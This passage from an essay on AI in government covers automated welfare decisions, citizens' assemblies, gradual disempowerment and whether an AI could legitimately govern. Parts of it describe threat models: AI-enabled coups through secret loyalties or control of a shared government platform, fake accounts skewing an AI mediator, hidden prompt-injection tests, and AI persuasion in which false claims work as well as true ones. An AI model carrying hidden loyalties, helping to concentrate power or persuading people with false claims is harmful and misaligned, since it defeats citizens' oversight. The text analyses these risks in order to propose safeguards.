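A parliament gives powers to a minister or an agency, so it isn't obvious that either may hand them to a machine. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that US law can allow this. Congress may delegate power if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise goal, which is clearer than the goals in many statutes. Officials choose that goal, so the software is more like a measuring instrument than an independent ruler. Courts also worry about delegating power to private companies partly because companies have financial interests, and software has none of its own.

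Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can exercise judgement. An agency that passes decisions to software it doesn't understand weakens the justification for that power. The Ombudsman's criticism of the aged-care department illustrates this danger.

Coglianese and Lehr are right that software doesn't necessarily take power away from officials. But Robodebt shows that a precise goal can still be unlawful. Their argument also fits older systems better than today's AI agents, which may work from broad written instructions such as "assess whether this person made reasonable efforts to find work". Those instructions are no more precise than the statute, so they leave the judgement to the model.

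A citizen who relies on a machine's answer may also find that the government isn't bound by it. In a 2018 Australian tax case, a man named Pintarich received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office later demanded the interest. Most of the judges held that the tax office had never decided to cancel it, because a decision needs a mental process and no official had gone through one.

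Australian drafting guidance now avoids the problem. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises that software needs express authority in law to make a decision. The law should also name the holder of a particular post, usually a minister or agency head, and treat the decision as theirs. Officials should take extra advice when drafting such a law if the decision involves judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". A 2026 bill on disability support would nevertheless allow computers to make decisions that involve judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warns that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review.

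### Remedies that match the failures

Naming a responsible office would give claimants someone to sue and parliament someone to question. This works best if the office-holder can change the rule and stop the system, so an agency head would suit the role better than a benefits officer. But Robodebt had ministers and agency heads throughout, so a title alone would have changed little. The office-holder should also have to confirm in writing, before launch, that the system is lawful, and attach the legal advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended something similar for Cabinet proposals. If the 2014 legal advice had gone to Cabinet with the plan, ministers could not later have blamed officials for leaving it out.

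The reasons given for an automated decision should include the calculation. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the system had calculated its figure, so people couldn't tell what to dispute. A table showing $500 of income in each fortnight would have let the warehouse worker see the mistake quickly. The Royal Commission also wanted departments to publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The Ombudsman found that the aged-care department had not carried out the commission's transparency recommendations, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

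People can only use those reasons if they can afford to appeal. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider legal aid's public value when funding it, and to stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal rulings. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a general point to either appeal or find and correct the cases of everyone in the same position. Under that rule, the department could not have settled one person's case and kept billing the others.

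Contestability is a person's practical ability to have a decision that affects them explained, reviewed and reversed. It depends on all of this, but it still leaves the people harmed by errors to find them. Auditors could also look for errors by checking random cases against original evidence such as payslips. If 1% of decisions were wrong, checking 300 would very probably turn up at least one. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, wants mandatory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent body to oversee them.

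That body should be able to halt a system as well as criticise it. The Ombudsman could investigate Robodebt but not stop it, and the Royal Commission proposed a body to monitor and audit. A body that can halt systems also needs a plan for what happens next. Pausing debt collection only delays the government's income, but pausing a system that pays pensions could leave people without food, so pension payments should continue at the last agreed rate while staff investigate.

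Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the law firm's advice in 2018, doubts that such reforms go far enough. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that they protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons governments build harmful systems. In Australia, ministers wanted savings and had promised to be tough on welfare recipients, and officials were eager to oblige them. An independent body with the power to halt a system wouldn't change what ministers want, but it wouldn't depend on the department that had promised the savings.

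## Would citizens still hold power, or only be consulted?

A successful appeal can restore one woman's housing benefit, but it doesn't let her change the rule for everyone or remove the minister who introduced it. Citizens need other powers to do those things. Suppose a council asks residents about a new bus route. Residents are heard if councillors read and consider their comments. They make the decision if their vote settles the route, and they can refuse it if it can't go ahead without their agreement. They can dismiss the councillors if there is a binding vote on removing them afterwards.

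An AI mediator could make people much better heard without giving them any of the other three powers. It might even weaken those powers, because ministers who think they already know what everyone wants may see less reason to hold a vote. Two national citizens' assemblies, neither of which gave AI a role, show how much citizens' power depends on who has the final say.

### Ireland and France

From 1983, the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution gave a foetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. In April 2017, a citizens' assembly voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend the clause instead of repealing it (The Journal, *No repeal*). 64% also favoured allowing abortion on request (The University Times, *Citizens Assembly Overwhelming Endorses Dramatic Increase in Abortion Access*, 2017).

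A parliamentary committee then voted on the recommendations one by one, and The Irish Times' *How the Eighth Amendment committee voted* reports that it rejected only two. The Journal's *Committee recommends legal abortion up to 12 weeks of pregnancy without restriction* notes that the committee agreed with the assembly on the 12-week limit but differed by voting 14 to 6 for repeal. Ireland can't change its constitution without a referendum, so either proposal needed the voters' approval. In May 2018 about two thirds voted for change, and that December parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit.

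Campaigners on both sides had attacked the assembly. In Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*, the Pro Life Campaign called it a "farce" that had given up any pretence of balance. Ailbhe Smyth, who led a coalition for repeal, told The Journal that the government had set it up cynically to avoid difficult decisions. Neither side had to accept the assembly's judgement, because each could make its case to voters a year later.

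In France's climate convention, 150 citizens chosen by lot drew up 149 proposals for cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, according to Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020). President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send the most fully developed ones "sans filtre" (without a filter) to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulations. The members adopted their report with 95% of the votes cast (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2020).

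According to Xony's *Emmanuel Macron on Convention Citoyenne*, an unsigned summary, Macron accepted 146 of the convention's proposals and rejected three, including a 4% tax on dividends and a speed limit of 110 km/h. Many of the others were weakened before becoming law. The convention wanted to ban advertising for the highest-emitting products in every medium, according to Réseau Action Climat's *Tableau comparatif* (2021), but the law passed in August 2021 banned it only for fossil fuels and, from 2028, for the most polluting cars. On environmental labels, the government's bill dropped a minimum size and made the rollout depend on an evaluation, according to a table from the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021). The bill also used an existing method for calculating a product's impact, which the same table says saved time without changing the aim.

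The convention also asked for a referendum on a constitutional guarantee of environmental protection, which 85% of its members supported, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Recommendations of the French Climate Assembly*. The two houses of parliament never agreed on the wording, so no referendum took place.

It is hard to say how many proposals France enacted, because people disagree about what counts as enacting one. *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by the campaign group Réseau Action Climat, lists 12 measures that were missing from the 2021 budget bill although the government considered them partly or fully carried out. For example, the convention asked for support for compostable packaging, and the government pointed to €80 million to help towns deal with food and garden waste.

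In May 2021, a member of parliament asked the environment minister a citizen's question about Macron's promise (Forteza, 2021, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC*). She renewed the question in January 2022, and it lapsed when her term ended that June.

The outcomes most likely differed because Irish politicians couldn't change the constitution without the voters' approval. In France, the president had made the promise, but ministers wrote the bill and parliament had promised nothing. The convention's members could complain about a weaker version but couldn't reject it. Voters could have voted Macron out in 2022, but that election was also about pensions, taxes and his opponent.

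The Irish assembly's proposals on abortion also dealt with one area of law, whereas the French ones affected advertisers, carmakers and many other industries. Irish opinion may also have shifted before the assembly met. But the French members deliberated for more than eight months and nearly all endorsed the result, so a lack of deliberation clearly wasn't the problem. Even if an AI mediator had raised their agreement from 95% to 99%, ministers would have been just as free to cut the proposals.

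### If the state no longer needs its citizens

Governments depend on citizens for more than votes. They tax wages, employ clerks and soldiers, and need most people to cooperate without being forced. This gives citizens some power between elections. The Chilean truck owners' strike of 1972 threatened the government because the country needed their trucks. Self-driving trucks under government control would have weakened the strike.

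In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society a little at a time as AI takes over what they do. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how this could end in an effective state run by AI without democratic participation.

AI might replace much paid work, so the state would collect more of its revenue from the companies that own the AI and less from wages. Ministries might replace clerks with AI agents, leaving fewer officials who could object to a bad policy or leak it. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and explain what the laws mean. The government would then have less to lose by ignoring the public, and educating people would no longer bring in much tax. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, and elections could continue throughout.

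The evidence is mostly indirect, because no state has reached this point. Some governments funded mainly by oil revenue have needed little from their citizens and given them little say. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place before the money arrives.

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, doubts that everyone would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, he argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If the systems do earn money, he argues, governments can tax it. He guesses that, if AI does what people intend, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong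 goals. He also expects people to have time to respond, because the change would be slow.

This offers little comfort to most citizens, because Davidson accepts that power could end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. A shopkeeper who owns no shares, for example, would then have lost her power.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article about liability for AI agents, says that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a formal power can survive after it has stopped having any effect. For example, the British monarch still approves every act of parliament, but no monarch has refused one since 1708. Voters might also keep their formal powers but lose their influence over government.

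Jedlička makes a better objection. He points out that every effect in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario reinforces the slide, whereas real people would notice what was happening, form movements and fight over it. He cites the historian Alex Roland's view that a technology only creates possibilities, and people decide whether to act on them.

Resistance on this scale makes a smooth, unnoticed decline in citizens' power much less likely. But strikes and refusals work best while the government still needs the people who refuse, so citizens would have to act before they lost that leverage.

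### If a few people control the system

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. The attempt failed within three days, partly because military units refused to storm the Russian parliament. People trying to seize a government have normally needed thousands of others to carry out their orders, any of whom might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They described three routes: a leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal to himself, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself.

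Hybrid government would make some of this easier. Suppose one platform pays public salaries, schedules the police and issues permits. Someone who controlled its instructions could delay judges' pay and refuse permits for protests without asking any clerk to break the law. A shared platform like the one in the United Arab Emirates would let the same instruction reach every ministry at once. No known coup has worked this way, so the danger is still a prediction.

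On the other hand, officials have never been very reliable at refusing unlawful orders. Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme ran for about four years with public servants at every level. An AI trained to reject such orders might do so more consistently than an official who fears losing his job. But whoever can retrain the AI can remove that behaviour, and a new version could be running across the whole government within hours. Replacing thousands of unwilling officials would take much longer, and people would notice.

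A coup would also be faster than gradual disempowerment. Davidson argues that by the time people recognise one, it may be too late to stop it, so safeguards have to exist beforehand.

### If machines shape what citizens say

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029. AI detects public anxiety about immigration, drafts a law for mass deportations and organises the signatures needed to put it to a vote. Thousands of invented people, including worried mothers and retired soldiers, argue for it online in perfect local dialects. The law passes with 58% of the vote. Every formal step is democratic, but voters have mistaken an online majority of invented people for their neighbours.

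The story is fiction, but fake participation is already common. In 2017 the United States telecommunications regulator asked for comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake, and that one college student had sent 7.7 million of them. Many of the comments repeated the same wording, which made the fakes easier to spot, but a language model could word each one differently.

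A small number of fake participants could also affect an AI mediator. In the earlier Polis example with 120 residents, the compromise of sending every second bus past the hospital scored 0.41, and sending every bus scored 0.12. Suppose an attacker added 20 fake accounts that rejected the compromise and supported sending every bus. If Polis treated them as a third group, the compromise would fall to 0.02 and sending every bus would win with 0.12. If Polis grouped them with the patients, the compromise would still win, but the attacker could try to avoid that grouping by having the accounts vote differently from the patients on other subjects.

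AI can also change what real people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

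The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second experiment, after about eight hours of coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
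|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

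The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner gave them false information.

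This fits earlier research reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). In that research, supplying many facts mattered more than tailoring messages to each person, though other studies have found that tailoring helps. David Altman's scenario may therefore put too much weight on personalised messages, but flooding people with claims would be even easier than personalising them.

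Most of the effect fades, however. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. The researchers also paid participants to have long conversations, which most voters would avoid. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first and by about 0.2 points months later. Opponents could use the same tools, and small campaigns could afford them.

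However, a persuader who reaches people just before a consultation closes gets nearly the full effect. An AI mediator that interviews citizens might also change their views while recording them, perhaps unintentionally, with no opponent in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

### Safeguards for each threat

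David Altman proposes marking AI-written content, running AI platforms in the public interest, and having independent experts audit algorithms. Davidson and colleagues propose checking AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable systems among several institutions, and setting rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups. Most of the other safeguards here come from ordinary democratic practice. The idea that they would carry over to AI in government is an inference, because no country is known to have tested them on an AI with real authority.

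| Safeguard | Threat it addresses | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to act on results or give reasons | Officials ignoring citizens | Yes, in eastern Belgium |
| Oversight bodies chosen by lot | Control by a few people | Yes, for citizens' assemblies |
| Limited terms for delegated powers | Powers that nobody can take back | Yes, in emergency laws |
| Several competing systems | Control by one supplier | In small experiments |
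| Publicly owned models | Control by private suppliers | Switzerland has built one |
| Verified participation | Fake submissions | Yes, in Estonian elections |
| Trained staff who could take over | A state that no longer needs people | Yes, in Dutch elections |

Since 2019, the German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, has had both the duty to respond and an oversight body. A permanent council of 24 people, drawn by lot from past participants, chooses subjects for citizens' assemblies and tracks what politicians do with their recommendations. Parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. Under a rule like that, a French minister couldn't have let the question about Macron's promise lapse.

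A similar council could oversee a national mediator. It could have its own staff and the right to see the statements at every stage of merging. Choosing members by lot makes it hard for a leader to fill the council with friends, and short terms leave less time to pressure members. But the members would be ordinary people who depend on experts to find a secret loyalty in a model, so the council should be able to hire auditors whom the government didn't choose.

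An AI's authority could expire after a fixed term unless parliament passed a new law to renew it. Most of the emergency powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired this way after two years. Members of parliament also voted every six months on whether to keep the powers, but they voted yes each time, so the reviews alone might have changed little. An expiry date would give parliament less control if the ministry had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, because parliament would then have to choose between renewing the AI's powers and leaving people without pensions.

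Ministries need staff who can take work back from AI. The Netherlands returned to paper ballots in 2008, after campaigners had shown how to tamper with its voting computers. It could do this because officials and volunteers could still count by hand. A benefits office could keep the same ability by processing a random share of its cases without AI and holding a full drill without it once a year. If AI handled 100,000 applications a week and the remaining staff could manage 10,000, the office would also need a plan for which applications to process first when AI was unavailable. The staff would cost money every year, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to let them go.

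Using several suppliers lets officials compare results and switch if one cheats. But the Habermolt trial suggested that models from different suppliers may still be biased in the same direction.

A publicly owned model would stop a company from changing a government's software for its own purposes. In September 2025, Swiss public research institutions released Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data are open to inspection. Apertus shows that a public body can build such a model, but not that the model could run a ministry. Public ownership would not stop a president who controls the public body from changing the model, so a council or court outside the government should have to approve any changes.

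Estonians have voted online since 2005 with a digital identity issued by the state. A consultation could use the same kind of check to give each resident one account, while storing names separately from opinions. Warren County's anonymous website could not have done this. But some people would stay away for fear of being identified, and others, such as recent migrants, might have no accepted identity document.

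Verified residents can still submit machine-written text, and others can still persuade them. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much against persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less convincing. A consultation could check for persuasion by asking a random half of participants for their opinions before they talk to the mediator, and the other half afterwards. If the second half leans further one way, the mediator may be changing opinions as well as collecting them.

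### Widening the role in stages

A government could expand from a town to the whole country in steps, extending either the AI's reach or its authority at each step, but not both. If something went wrong, investigators would have a better idea of the cause. The sequence below is a suggestion based on the evidence so far, not a published plan.

| Step | What changes | What someone has to show first |
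|---|---|---|
| One town, mediator only | The AI proposes compromises and the council decides | The council will answer each proposal in public and can run the process without AI |
| Ten very different towns | Reach | Rare complaints survive the summaries, and people know what happened to their ideas |
| One region | Reach | Hired attackers can't change results unnoticed |
| The country, advice only | Reach | Regrouping participants doesn't change the outcome, and random samples endorse the final text |
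| The country, small reversible decisions | Authority | The AI makes fewer serious errors than staff, appeals work, and staff have passed a drill |
| Any further power | Authority | Parliament or voters have examined the record and passed a new law with an end date |

Trials in towns need paid attackers because few people have a reason to cheat in a local consultation. A government would learn almost nothing from ten honest trials about bus routes about how the system would handle a transport budget worth billions. It could pay independent teams to enter fake residents, hide instructions to the AI in comments and try to persuade participants, as companies pay people to break into their networks. The teams should earn more if they succeed.

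Small trials also can't detect rare errors. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one serious mistake in 10,000 decisions, evaluators would have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no serious mistakes. A town that makes 5,000 decisions a year would need six years. A country that makes ten million could gather the same evidence in about a day, but a system with an error rate of one in 10,000 would harm 1,000 people a year there. Before the AI decides anything, it could run alongside human officials across the country, with its answers recorded but not used. Evaluators could then check its answers and the officials' decisions against the original evidence.

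The companies that sell the system and the ministers who announced it shouldn't judge whether it has passed its tests. An oversight council chosen by lot could publish the tests and pass marks in advance, and parliament or the voters could then decide whether to go on. A pass should allow them to go on without obliging them to, because people may have good reasons to refuse a system that works well.

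Citizens should also be able to reverse a step without waiting for a disaster. Suppose the system spreads to ten regions, and voters in one decide after two years to go back to human officials. If staff can take over within a month and services continue, the right to refuse has worked. Evaluators could also compare that region with the other nine.

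## If an AI governed well, would it be right to let it?

Suppose a country of 50 million people holds a free and fair referendum on letting an AI set the national budget for ten years. Thirty million people vote, and 55% say yes. The AI belongs to the public and has passed every test that an independent council could devise. Parliament gives up its power to change the AI's decisions. Someone who voted no could accept all this and still doubt that the AI has any right to decide what happens to her taxes.

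### The argument from competence

The simplest case for the AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government is justified by the results it produces for the people it governs.
2. An AI would produce better results than human politicians do.
3. Therefore, the AI should govern.

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends something close to the first premise. He thinks democracy is valuable only as a tool, so people should keep it if it protects their rights and welfare better than the alternatives. The view is attractive because bad government kills people. If a ministry moves ambulances out of a district to please voters elsewhere and someone dies waiting for one, the fact that the minister was elected will hardly console the family.

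The second premise is strongest when it relies mainly on the AI's lack of temptations, and less on its intelligence. A finance minister wants to be re-elected and may have friends who would profit from building a road. An AI could judge a bridge in a safe constituency by the same standard as one in a marginal constituency. Eleftheria Online, a Greek news site, attributes to Sam Altman the argument that a robot president would take no bribes, have no personal ambitions and measure public opinion constantly, but it gives no source. Eagleman (2026), in *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?*, similarly asks whether our grandchildren will still vote for a human president, with a party and human weaknesses.

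People made similar arguments for rule by engineers long before AI. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, Lepore described the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which was popular in the United States and Canada. Its members wanted scientists and engineers to run society without elections, politicians or money. Those engineers could work out where a dam would produce the most electricity, but they couldn't determine from their training whether the electricity was worth flooding somebody's valley.

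An AI without greed can still be unreliable, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and people could still bribe those who build or supervise it. But human governments have these problems too, so an AI might still govern better overall. The rest of the argument matters most if an AI would govern better.

### Altman's president and Lepore's answer

The idea of an AI president came up in Altman's 2023 conversation with Joe Rogan; Altman and Lepore never debated it. A listener's blog post, *The Sam Altman Effect (Open AI)* (2024), reports that Rogan raised the idea. By that account, Altman first said that we are very far from a system capable of governing, then described one that could consult everyone on Earth. Rogan worried that one political side might capture such a system. He was uncomfortable with letting AI make decisions now, but also with letting today's politicians make them.

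Lepore replied in the New York Times on 17 September 2025, almost two years later. She quotes Altman's enthusiasm but not his caveat, which makes his speculation sound more like a plan. But she objects to people having no say over the machine's rules, however well it works, so her reply doesn't depend on his timetable.

Most of Lepore's essay is about who writes a constitution. In 1778 the Massachusetts legislature sent the towns a draft, and they rejected it mainly because the legislature had written it. Many also objected that it gave the people no way to amend it. Lepore quotes Lexington's residents, who wanted a door to "be left open". The state then held a convention, whose 1780 constitution is still in force after more than 100 amendments. An AI that had interviewed everyone in Massachusetts might have written a better draft, but that wouldn't have answered the towns' main objection.

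Lepore also told NPR (2026) that democratic deliberation has to happen face to face. This goes too far, since 50 million people can't all meet in person and most of national politics has never worked that way. According to the Business Standard review of her book (2026), her picture of the liberal state can verge on the sentimental. But her argument about constitutions doesn't depend on people deliberating in person.

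The referendum meets some of her objections, since the budget AI belongs to the public and voters approved it. But voters may no longer be able to change its rules in year three.

### Who decides what "better" means?

Suppose the AI has to choose between two budgets and can perfectly predict their effects over ten years. Budget A raises average income by 8% and the incomes of the poorest tenth by 2%. Budget B raises average income by 6% and the incomes of the poorest tenth by 7%. To compare the budgets, the AI multiplies each gain by a weight and adds the results.

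| Weight on average income | Weight on the poorest tenth | Score of budget A | Score of budget B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 6.50 | 6.25 |
| 65% | 35% | 5.90 | 6.35 |

The winner changes when the weight on the poorest passes two sevenths, or about 29%. Better predictions wouldn't help the AI choose between a weight of 25% and one of 35%, because two people who agree about every fact can still disagree about how much the poorest should count. *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, in The New Atlantis, points out that we have to align human desires with one another before we can align AI with them.

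Altman proposes asking everyone. That could work for a single number, since the AI could take the middle answer. But a budget involves many such choices at once, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as they did with the three draft statements. When that happens, even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants doesn't identify one collective preference, and someone has to choose a rule for deciding between the options.

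How the AI asks for people's views would also matter. During France's Yellow Vests crisis of 2019, the government and the protesters used the same company's technology to run rival consultations. Rymon reports that the government's version had four themes, chosen in advance, and no way for people to debate. The protesters' version had eight themes, let people vote and argue, and showed which proposals were popular. An AI president would have to make similar choices before it started interviewing citizens.

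A defender of the budget AI could propose that citizens set the weights and the AI find the budget that best fits them. This is a good answer for bus timetables, where the goals are clear, but people often discover their priorities for a national budget only when they see the consequences. A voter who gave the poorest a weight of 25% might change her mind on learning that her choice would close the only hospital in a poor region. She would need to see the budget before it became final, and someone would need the power to send it back, a power parliaments already have.

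### Could anyone check that it had worked?

If an AI governed a country for ten years, nobody could see how those years would have gone under human ministers. Suppose growth averaged 2% a year before the referendum and 2.4% under the AI. If growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, chance alone would move a ten-year average by about 0.6 points (2 divided by the square root of 10), so the 0.4-point improvement could easily be luck. The AI would have to raise growth by about 1.2 points for the effect to stand out clearly after ten years, and an improvement of 0.4 points would take almost a century to confirm. This calculation assumes that one year's luck doesn't affect the next.

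Narrower tests would be more informative. The AI could publish a forecast for every project, and auditors could check whether about 80% of the projects it gave an 80% chance of finishing on time did so. They could also compare regions where it controlled spending with regions where it didn't. These methods can show whether the AI predicts well, but not whether it gives the right weight to the interests of the poorest people.

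How well a country is governed may also depend on elections. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press, and argued that governments that face voters and critics have a strong incentive to prevent one. A system that avoids the temptations of elections would also lack that incentive. Its designers would have to replace it, and nobody has yet shown that interviews with citizens would be an adequate substitute.

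### Does knowing better give anyone the right to rule?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop eating butter, but she has no right to take it from him. Her expertise gives him a reason to listen to her, but it doesn't by itself give her the right to command him.

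Estlund thinks political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Any list of the wise will fail this test, because people can reasonably suspect those on it of sharing a bias that nobody has identified. University graduates, for example, may know more economics but also share an interest in policies that favour graduates.

This objection only partly applies to an AI, since appointing one doesn't rank one citizen above another. People could still suspect it of hidden bias, and the evidence on AI delegates gives them grounds to.

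Joseph Raz offers a better reply in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. A patient who obeys a pharmacist about which pills not to combine loses nothing she cares about. If the budget AI helped every citizen in this way, refusing its decisions would look like refusing the pharmacist's instructions. But Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Unlike most choices about pills, the choice between railways and hospitals is plausibly such a matter.

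Estlund himself gives a case where competence comes close to conferring authority. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who knows what to do orders the passengers to help the injured. Estlund argues that a passenger who refuses still has a duty to obey, because refusing is wrong. A defender of AI government could say the same about people who reject an AI's much better budget. But the passengers must obey within seconds to avoid chaos, while a country has months to argue about a budget and its citizens disagree about what they are trying to achieve. The comparison would better fit an AI that directed rescue teams after an earthquake, at least until the emergency ended.

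### Rule by something nobody understands

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher builds on Estlund's argument. He thinks a legitimate procedure has to give people some chance to take part in it and understand it, and that rule by algorithm can prevent both. A system may be hidden because its owners keep the code or data secret, or it may be opaque because its reasoning is too complicated for people to follow even after the owners have published everything.

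In *Will AI turn voters into livestock?*, Jakobson reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that AI could build administrative systems as far beyond our understanding as ours are beyond a cow's. A cow can watch people and understand some of what they do, but it knows nothing of the financial markets and laws that determine its fate. Lepore sees a precedent in monarchy, according to Szalai's *Rule by automation*. Lepore argues that kings relied on mysteries known only to God, and that rule by algorithm would again rest on knowledge that people can't have.

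However, voters already obey institutions they barely understand. Few Britons could explain how the Bank of England sets interest rates, though its decisions can add hundreds of pounds to a monthly mortgage payment. Most people couldn't follow a constitutional court's reasoning either. If this kind of ignorance made authority illegitimate, much of modern government would be illegitimate too.

This reply works against the demand that every citizen understand every decision, but less well against the weaker demand that somebody independent be able to understand each one. Thousands of lawyers can read a court's judgment and explain any mistakes to everyone else. The Bank of England publishes minutes of its rate decisions, and its governor must write a public letter when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. The government sets that target, 2%, and parliament can change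 the law that makes the Bank independent. The budget AI would have a far wider mandate than the Bank, because it would have to weigh every public goal against every other.

So Danaher's objection depends on what the AI can show outsiders. It would be about as open to criticism as a central bank if independent economists could test its reasons and confirm that those reasons produced the budget, but not if even its own developers couldn't trace why it had cut hospital spending. Appointing a spokesman wouldn't help. Rymon cites a warning from Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that people may invent explanations afterwards for decisions they don't understand.

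### Equals and masters

Even if the budget AI were open, accurate and kind, some philosophers would object to the relationship it creates. On the relational view, which Niko Kolodny develops in *The Pecking Order* (2023), a wise aristocrat who governed well would still be everyone's superior, and democracy matters because it lets people live together without some ranking below others.

But Kolodny's complaint concerns subordination to another person, and the AI isn't one. If no human controlled the AI, all 50 million citizens would have equally little power over the budget, and none would stand above the others. This seems a good reply, but if nobody controls the AI, nobody can correct it. If a few people can correct it, they become the superiors that Kolodny worries about. Sharing that power among all citizens would avoid both problems, and would also put the budget back under democratic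 control.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because he lives at the master's mercy even if the master never interferes. Pettit calls this domination. The same objection applies to the budget AI, since a poor region might receive more money each year for seven years and still have no way to stop the AI from cutting it off in the eighth.

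One reply is that software applying published rules has no whims, so it might dominate people less than an official with wide discretion. This is right for a fixed formula that parliament wrote, but less convincing for an AI that weighs each case afresh and makes decisions nobody can predict. Pettit himself supports some delegation. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he favours independent commissions for decisions in which politicians have too great a personal interest, such as where to draw electoral boundaries. His concern is whether the public keeps control of the body that receives the power.

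Altman's president would also have power over people because it would know what each of them thinks. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that the East German secret police needed about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants to watch 16 million people, about one for every 60 inhabitants. AI could watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost. A president that had talked to everyone "at a very deep level", as Altman put it, would have a file on everyone. Even if it used the files only to improve the budget, people who knew about them might be more careful about what they told it.

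### The many and the knowledgeable

These objections all allow that the AI may decide better than citizens. Hélène Landemore disputes the general idea behind this in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that a large, varied group can make better decisions than a few clever people, because its members notice different things in discussion and their errors cancel out in a vote.

The mathematics of voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options. The majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter has only a 45% chance, the majority of the 101 is right about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate does even worse.

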